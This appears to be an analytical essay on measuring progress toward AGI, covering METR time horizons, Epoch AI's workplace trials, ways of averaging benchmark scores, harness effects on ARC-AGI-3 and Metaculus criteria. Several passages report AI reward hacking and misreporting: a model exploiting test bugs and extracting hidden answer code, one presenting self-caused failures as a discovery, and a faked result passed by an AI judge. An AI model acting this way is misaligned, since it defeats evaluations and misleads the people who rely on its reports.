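The stricter 80% standard can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% but a shorter one at 80%, though the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. Many jobs require a success rate much higher than 80%. If the curve for Claude Mythos Preview kept its shape up to 99%, its horizon at that level would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because measuring them accurately would take many more short tasks.

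However, the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. METR's fit for recent years shows the horizon doubling every 129 days. The gap between the two horizons is large, but at that rate, a model that can do 17-hour tasks half the time should be followed within about eleven months by one that can do them 80% of the time.

By 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 in its collection took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less.

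Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

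In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post with results from a harder collection that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is presumably for 50% reliability. If the usual ratio holds, the same models could do four- to ten-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

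### Work that needs judgement

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

The open-ended tasks in the November collection showed a similar gap. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had called Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks".

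Epoch AI ran the most direct comparison with a real workplace, using its own. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff then marked the work against the standards they apply to each other.

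In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a human had submitted it. The requirements that models meet may also be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

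Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

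Epoch is a small organisation with high standards, and 11 tasks is a small sample. An ordinary office might have accepted some of the results. Although every model failed every remaining task, the test also gets harder over time because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, it removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

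AI's progress on benchmarks has outpaced its effect on jobs before. OpenAI built GDPval, an expensive benchmark of realistic professional tasks from across the American economy. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark came out, but Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that AI's economic effects remained muted.

### How long the rise can last

The second premise says that nothing known will stop the trend. This is weaker than it sounds, because many trends end for reasons that nobody foresaw. The shape of the curve so far doesn't help much either. Compare a quantity that doubles every year for ever with one that starts the same way but levels off at 1,000:

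| Years | Doubles for ever | Levels off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After four years, ordinary measurement error would make the curves impossible to tell apart. METR makes the same point about its own data. It sees no sign of a slowdown, but says that if one fitted a levelling-off curve, tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

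Spending on chips drives part of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Ten more years at 2.5 would multiply the quarterly additions by more than 9,000, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying for that much. Growth from spending will therefore have to slow eventually, although chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of chips.

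Another part comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and software rewards the successful ones. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons had been growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had spent little on reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly, but only until it made up a sizable share of their budgets. By November 2026 the slowdown hadn't come, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

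The trend could also speed up. According to Newsroom America, a METR study published in November suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI gets better at AI research, future progress could be faster than past growth rates suggest. But research depends heavily on choosing what to work on, which is the kind of judgement that METR and Epoch both found lacking in AI.

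It is therefore reasonable to expect scores to rise for several more years, but they may stop rising before AI systems meet a given definition of AGI, especially a strict one.

### The monkey in the tree

Hubert Dreyfus thought the argument from steady progress rested on a mistake he called the first step fallacy. He complained that AI researchers assumed they had been moving along a continuum with intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement in a program counted as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Climbing does bring the monkey steadily closer to the Moon, but only until it reaches the top of the tree.

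The first of four fallacies in Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* is treating narrow intelligence as lying on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described its quiz-playing system, Watson, as a first step into a new era of "cognitive systems". Neither led to a machine that could do much else. Dreyfus thought the obstacle on this supposed continuum had always been common sense, the enormous stock of ordinary knowledge that people use without noticing.

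In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks developed the comparison further by likening AI research since 1956 to the history of flight. In his analogy, the early decades produced balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning supplied an engine light enough for powered aircraft. Aircraft transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expected AI to be just as important. But he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which aeroplanes can't do however much engineers improve them, because it takes a rocket, which works on different principles. He added that we don't know how strong the gravity is in the case of AI. If the Earth were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be powerful enough to leave it, and nobody could have worked this out two hundred years ago.

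Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy that fitted them. All these comparisons share that weakness. They are convincing because we already know that trees and aeroplanes don't reach the Moon. Someone who thinks AI is more like climbing a long staircase could offer an equally vivid analogy, in which every step brings us closer to the top. To decide between the analogies, we need to compare what they predict.

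If the current kind of progress cannot lead to general intelligence, the abilities that general intelligence depends on should stay near zero while other scores improve. If it can, those abilities should improve too, perhaps a few years later. The past year's evidence mostly favours the second view. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects whose quality no program can reliably check, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. However, METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that models designed. That result could precede rapid improvement, or it could reflect an ability that this kind of progress won't produce.

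The comparison also fails because a tree can't help the monkey design a rocket, whereas AI systems already write software and run experiments for people looking for better kinds of AI. Even if present methods can't reach the goal, they may shorten the search for methods that can.

One reader of Brooks's essay objected that, unlike the empty space between the Earth and the Moon, the space between present AI and human-level AI is full of interesting things. The reader suggested organic chemistry as a better comparison. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the substances found in living things, but chemists made more and more of them in the laboratory, with no single leap from dead matter to living matter. The comparison suits the view that the mind is a machine with many parts that engineers can build separately. The reader conceded, though, that useful intermediate results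 might also encourage people to build longer ladders to the Moon.

### Parts nobody had listed

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, makes a related objection. It argues that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve them. Until a driverless car can stay in its lane, its engineers can't find out how it handles windblown rubbish. Once it can deal with rubbish, it covers enough miles to start driving into fire scenes. Hardly anyone predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into a construction site and get stuck in wet concrete. So engineers can make rapid progress while their estimate of the remaining work grows.

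According to the essay, this explains why people keep changing the tests for general intelligence. People thought chess required general intelligence until programs played it well by searching through moves. Most people would have said an advanced biology exam required substantial reasoning, until GPT-4 passed one with what the essay calls shallow reasoning and an enormous amount of knowledge. On this view, critics can fairly change the test, since they have learned something about what the old one measured.

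This explains past overconfidence well, but it doesn't show that the list of hidden parts never ends. An AGI also doesn't have to be perfect, just as driverless taxis didn't. They arrived years later than their developers had promised and still meet situations nobody planned for, but they are now an ordinary commercial service in several American cities.

A more specific problem with the third premise is that the trend has a known cause that doesn't apply equally everywhere. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, since nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. One could try using an AI judge instead, but the judge that passed GPT-5.5's fake bathroom would have rewarded the model for faking it.

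The Remote Labor Index is again the best evidence on the other side. Scores on ring designs and animated advertisements rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. They should have stayed low if progress were confined to checkable tasks, so either skills learned on those tasks carry over to other work, or developers have found ways to train on that work too. The index is also limited, because each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files. An agent never has to find out what a vague client wants, or tell a client that the project is a bad idea.

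The Center for AI Safety's data also undermine the idea that the remaining tasks are just longer ones. Agents fail more often on METR's software tasks as the time a person would need increases, but this isn't true of the freelance projects. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. So we can't use longer time horizons in software to predict when machines will be able to do the other tasks. METR itself expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

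### What sceptics think is missing

Sceptics who accept the charts usually say that models lack some ability that present methods won't supply, most often the ability to learn on the job. A new employee is often not much use in her first week, but becomes valuable because she remembers what went wrong and learns how the place works. A typical language model stops learning when its training ends. It can read notes about earlier work, but the notes don't change the model.

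METR's comparisons leave out much of this advantage, because the people in them also start with little context. METR describes its two-hour tasks as ones that a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well might need much less time.

A machine may not need to learn the way people do. A harness can store notes and give the model the relevant ones when it next needs them, much as a locum doctor treats patients she has never met by reading their files. But the doctor also draws on years of experience that isn't in the files, and a system that relies on notes will lack whatever it didn't record. Chollet's and Shanahan's definitions center on the ability to learn. Under a definition that requires only that the work gets done, learning matters to the extent that notes are a poor substitute for it.

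A second missing ability is learning from little data. By the age of thirteen, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as much. But the child also sees, touches and tastes things, and starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. And once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a page of instructions.

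Games offer a way to test whether models' skill is all memory. Training data contains a lot about *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, but much less about its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of its runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, compared with about 95% for the best human players. This suggests that the models' skill is not all memory. But the two games are similar, and a fairer test would use games unlike anything in the training data, as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tries to do.

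The third is reliability, because small error rates add up over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a twenty-step job only 36% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and go back. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic, which improved the results.

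Of these abilities, reliability seems to fit the third premise best. The 80% horizons show that it has improved along with other abilities, so it looks like more of the same. It is harder to tell whether learning on the job and learning from little data fit, because the main charts barely measure them. The Epoch Capabilities Index could keep rising for years without progress on either, and it might hardly move if a model improved at one of them.

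### What researchers thought in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means using bigger models, more data and more computing power without changing the basic method.

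The 76% figure, which people still quote, reflects opinions from early 2025 about systems that are now obsolete. The best model's 50% time horizon was about an hour then and is about a working week now. The Remote Labor Index didn't exist yet. Researchers had good reason in 2025 to doubt that models could do long projects, but they would need a different reason to doubt it today.

It is harder to say whether events have proved the majority wrong, because besides scaling, developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning, taught models to reason at length, and built elaborate harnesses around them. A respondent who answered "unlikely" could say these were the new ideas she thought were necessary. Someone who disagreed could reply that the first reasoning models came out in 2024, before the survey, so they were part of the current approaches. The respondents may also have used different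 definitions of AGI.

### Barriers that fell

Defenders of the trend argument answer any list of missing abilities by pointing out that earlier lists proved wrong. Second Thoughts acknowledged in 2023 that people had recently made many confident claims that AI wouldn't do something for a long time, only to see AI do it almost at once, but it still offered its own list. It argued that language models were succeeding at tasks that need no context and that a qualified person could do in a few minutes without revising anything. It compared them to a tennis player whose wins in all four major tournaments give no reason to expect victory in the Tour de France. It warned against assuming that the models would soon manage long, creative work, and doubted that simply making them bigger would lead to AGI.

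Three years later, models do software tasks that need constant revision and take people a week. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results are strong evidence against the view that present methods can only produce quick, shallow answers.

The record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that machines will not do a particular task, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. People tend to name barriers they can test, such as winning at chess or passing an exam, and engineers can usually train machines to pass tests that are easy to run. The barriers that remain may have lasted because they are different in kind. Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon, who had watched earlier barriers fall, forecast that machines would do any human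 work by 1985, and he was wrong by at least four decades.

The barriers that machines have passed can also support opposite conclusions about intelligence. Each time a machine passed a test without what people thought the test required, Dreyfus's followers could say that real intelligence lay elsewhere. But human intelligence may instead be largely a long list of abilities that seem to need something special until a machine has them. People who want functional matching don't have to decide which view is right, because they can track which abilities machines still lack. The question matters for people who define AGI by how efficiently it learns, since a machine could acquire every ability on the list through enormous amounts of training and still learn inefficiently.

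## Turning many abilities into one verdict

Even after working out which abilities a machine has, we must still decide whether it counts as an AGI. Because the abilities are so uneven, the answer depends on how far a strength, such as brilliance at mathematics, makes up for a weakness, such as a poor memory, and more testing can't settle that.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. They express each score as a number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) above or below the human average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the average on a mathematics contest, in about the top 3% of people, and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, in about the bottom 16%. Its average is 0.49, so it looks a little better than the average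 person overall. That figure also mixes two comparison groups, because the human mathematics scores come from experts and the puzzle scores from non-experts.

Morris and colleagues define a jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a model's scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, which improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. A low index doesn't mean a model is capable, since one that did equally badly at everything would have an index of zero. A model can also be at human level on average without being much like a human. Morris and colleagues therefore think of AGI as a minimum level that all of a system's abilities must reach, which already favours one way of combining the scores over the others.

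### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to put a number on AGI, defines it as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adds up scores from ten domains of ability, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate.

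| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
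| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address heard earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out text | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any newer models to their website, so the 57% describes a system from 2025 that later models have far surpassed. In principle, anyone can produce a new score by working through the definition's list of tasks by hand, but they accept that different graders may reach different totals.

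Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. Users compensate by putting everything relevant, such as an entire program, into the text the model reads before it answers. They also give models search engines because their recall is unreliable. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Rereading everything each time takes a lot of computation, and it stops working when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

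The equal weights are also a choice, and they strongly affect the total. GPT-5 had nearly full marks in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and averaged 40% of the available marks in the other seven domains. Its total would be 74% if those three domains carried 60% of the weight, and 46% if they carried 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory without any thought of judging AI, but that people chose the weights and the pass mark for that purpose and ought to disclose them.

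*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of the generality score to sensing and moving, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. The other half is the average of four mental domains. A system that scored 90 in each mental domain and 10 in sensing and moving would get 50 overall, compared with 74 if all five domains were weighted equally.

None of this affects what counts as a perfect score. Whatever the weights, a system scores 100% only with full marks in every domain, so the weights change only how far away AGI seems. Full marks are a demanding standard, since they require recognising rhythms and judging music, and plenty of well-educated adults can't keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, which is more than having a college degree. Anyone who finds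 this too strict has to set a lower pass mark, and then which systems pass can depend on how the scores are combined.

### Four averages of the same scores

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and the pass mark is 80.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by ten | 82 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 72 | No |
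| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of 1/score | 50 | No |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10 | No |

A second system that scored 78 in every domain would get 78 by all four methods and fail each time. But every method except the arithmetic mean would rank it above the system that had just passed.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for using the arithmetic mean, because it allows excellence in one domain to compensate for complete failure in another. All four methods belong to a single family, the generalised mean:

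$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of domains and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score in domain *i*. The formula raises every score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

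Lower values of *p* are stricter because they give low scores more influence. With *p* at −1, each score of 90 in the example contributes 1/90 to the sum, and the score of 10 contributes 1/10. The one weak domain therefore contributes as much as the nine strong ones combined.

Fourati doesn't pick a single value. He averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which he calls the area under the curve. A system with the same score everywhere loses nothing by this, while an uneven one loses a lot. He used the total of 58% for GPT-5 that appeared in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper:

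| Model | Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the number used in place of a zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its true geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, here a millionth of full marks. With a billionth, the geometric mean would be 8%, and with a hundredth it would be 39%. The choice of a millionth is arbitrary, because nobody has measured GPT-5's memory that precisely, and the 24% also partly depends on it.

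Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. The larger increase seems roughly right for some purposes, since an assistant that remembers a little of last week is far more useful than one that remembers nothing. But reported progress would then depend heavily on the choice of *p*.

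Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because benchmark percentages have no common scale. The slightly later GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one mathematics contest and 1% on a harder one, so almost any overall figure would match some benchmark.

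The same problem affects Fourati's second test, which combines 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1's scores have an arithmetic mean of 58% but a harmonic mean of about 11%, largely because of that 1%. Most adults would score nothing on the harder contest either, so the harmonic mean penalizes GPT-5.1 for a weakness it shares with nearly everyone. A strict average makes sense as a test of human breadth only if the scores show how a system compares with people. Fourati does say that any such score must be interpreted in light of its benchmarks, which would need to cover all the essential faculties.

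It is also unclear how finely to divide abilities, because with enough divisions everybody would score zero on something. The domain scores are sums of smaller scores. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing because it transcribed speech perfectly and had a fairly good voice, though it scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. Fourati calculates that if the scores within each domain were combined by geometric mean instead of added, the 60% would fall almost to zero, and the 70% for on-the-spot reasoning would fall to 19%.

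The right method depends on what the verdict is for. If people use a system for separate tasks that each need one ability, and can take the tasks it fails elsewhere, the arithmetic mean is a fair guide to how often it will help them. If a job needs every ability at once, the weakest one may decide whether the system can do it at all. A legal assistant that writes superbly but forgets each client's instructions overnight could not do the job. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Fourati about this. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its worst component, warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

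### Which system took the test?

Before combining scores, testers have to decide whether they are scoring a model alone or together with its harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Changing the harness can change the result more than changing the model.

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple games based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for the same model in two different harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the provider adapter, used OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long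 conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most reports compared Astra's best scores, 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it. Even at the lowest effort setting, Astra scored higher with the adapter than it did at any setting without it. With a pass mark of 80%, the same model would therefore pass or fail depending on whether it could retain its reasoning.

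OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% figure. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the launch, Wu (2026) interprets the 62.7% as closer to the ability of the model alone and the 99.9% as the ability of an optimised system. Wu doesn't consider the higher figure cheating, since nobody uses a model without memory and tools, but objects to treating it as "99.9% of AGI".

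It isn't clear which harness is fairer. The human baseline players could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, and Astra can't do this in the standard harness. But outsiders can't inspect the hidden reasoning, and a common set of conditions makes it easier to compare different companies' models. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and it now publishes both results. A third harness also let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had nothing similar.

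With the adapter, Astra was also more efficient than people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. However, counting actions doesn't account for any useful knowledge Astra brought from its training, and that knowledge would lower its score on Chollet's measure.

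Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that the real world is more complicated and open-ended. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

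The same question comes up when a company has several models. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. Counting the discovery as evidence that Astra is an AGI therefore combines the abilities of two systems.

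### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, looked at Astra's results in September 2026 after prominent people in the industry declared that AGI was here. They had not named a definition or a test, so the Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

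Astra's benchmark scores were very uneven:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
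| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

Wu concludes from such figures that Astra rivals or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails when a process is long and its goal vague. This fits what METR and Epoch AI found when they gave models open-ended work. But the percentages alone don't show where Astra is weaker than people. Most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath and badly on Humanity's Last Exam, while a competent office worker might find AutomationBench fairly easy. One would need human scores on all six to tell whether the profile is uneven in the way that matters for AGI.

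Many of the historical tests had no direct results. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by pointing to how they built it. Other tests require a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A language model can't attempt that without a robot.

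The Society also included ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus cited these criteria in response to the claims about Astra.

Another way to combine abilities is to count how many tasks a system passes. This ignores how badly it fails the others. If the pass mark for each task were 80, the system with nine scores of 90 and one of 10 would pass the test, while the one with 78 everywhere would fail every task. Allowing two failures makes the test more forgiving than taking the lowest score, but the tasks can be much harder than anything an ordinary adult does. Hardly anyone has both written a prize-winning book and made a Nobel-worthy discovery, so a machine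 could match a typical person at everything and still fail.

### Percentiles without a total

Under Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, a system gets a separate score for each cognitive faculty and no total. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would work out what percentage of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms. They would publish the ten percentages as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

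Percentiles put the faculties on a common human scale, which Fourati's 17 benchmarks lacked. A system that solves a third of some very hard problems might be in the 99th percentile, and one that solves 90% of some easy ones might be in the 20th. But percentiles barely distinguish between performances that exceed the best human's.

Evaluators still have to choose how to combine scores, because each faculty covers many tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest pooling the task scores or fitting a statistical model to them, without requiring either. Their list has ten entries, as does that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the entries differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, and they list attention and social cognition separately. They call their list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't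 fit it.

Burnell and colleagues avoid declaring that any profile amounts to AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical set of tests captures the full range of human ability. They are much more definite about failure, writing that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is the minimum rule again, but they use it only to rule systems out, which is sensible given the limits of testing. The rule does depend on the ten faculties being the right ones, and they say researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each affects real-world performance.

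The framework has not yet produced a verdict on any real system. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to fill them in. Many tests are public, so models may have seen the answers, and test coverage of some faculties has large gaps. Google therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that Burnell and colleagues list as least covered: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Good tests would make the profiles more accurate, but somebody who needs a yes or no, such as someone writing a forecasting question, would still have to choose a percentile and decide how many faculties may fall below it.

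## How the definition moves the forecast date

Some forecasters predict a date for AGI without specifying what would count. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Benaich grades his predictions a year later, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks what he will grade this one against. Benaich requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

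Forecasting websites publish resolution criteria, the written conditions for counting a question as answered. These criteria define AGI for the forecast, whatever the question's title suggests.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The best-known AGI forecasts come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. Two of its questions have been open since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has easier conditions than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

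| | Weakly general system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions | Scores at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
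| Mathematics or code | Reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
| Action | Learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
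| Structure | One unified system | One unified system |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, and its silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a typed conversation. Winograd questions test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions chosen to expose the machine.

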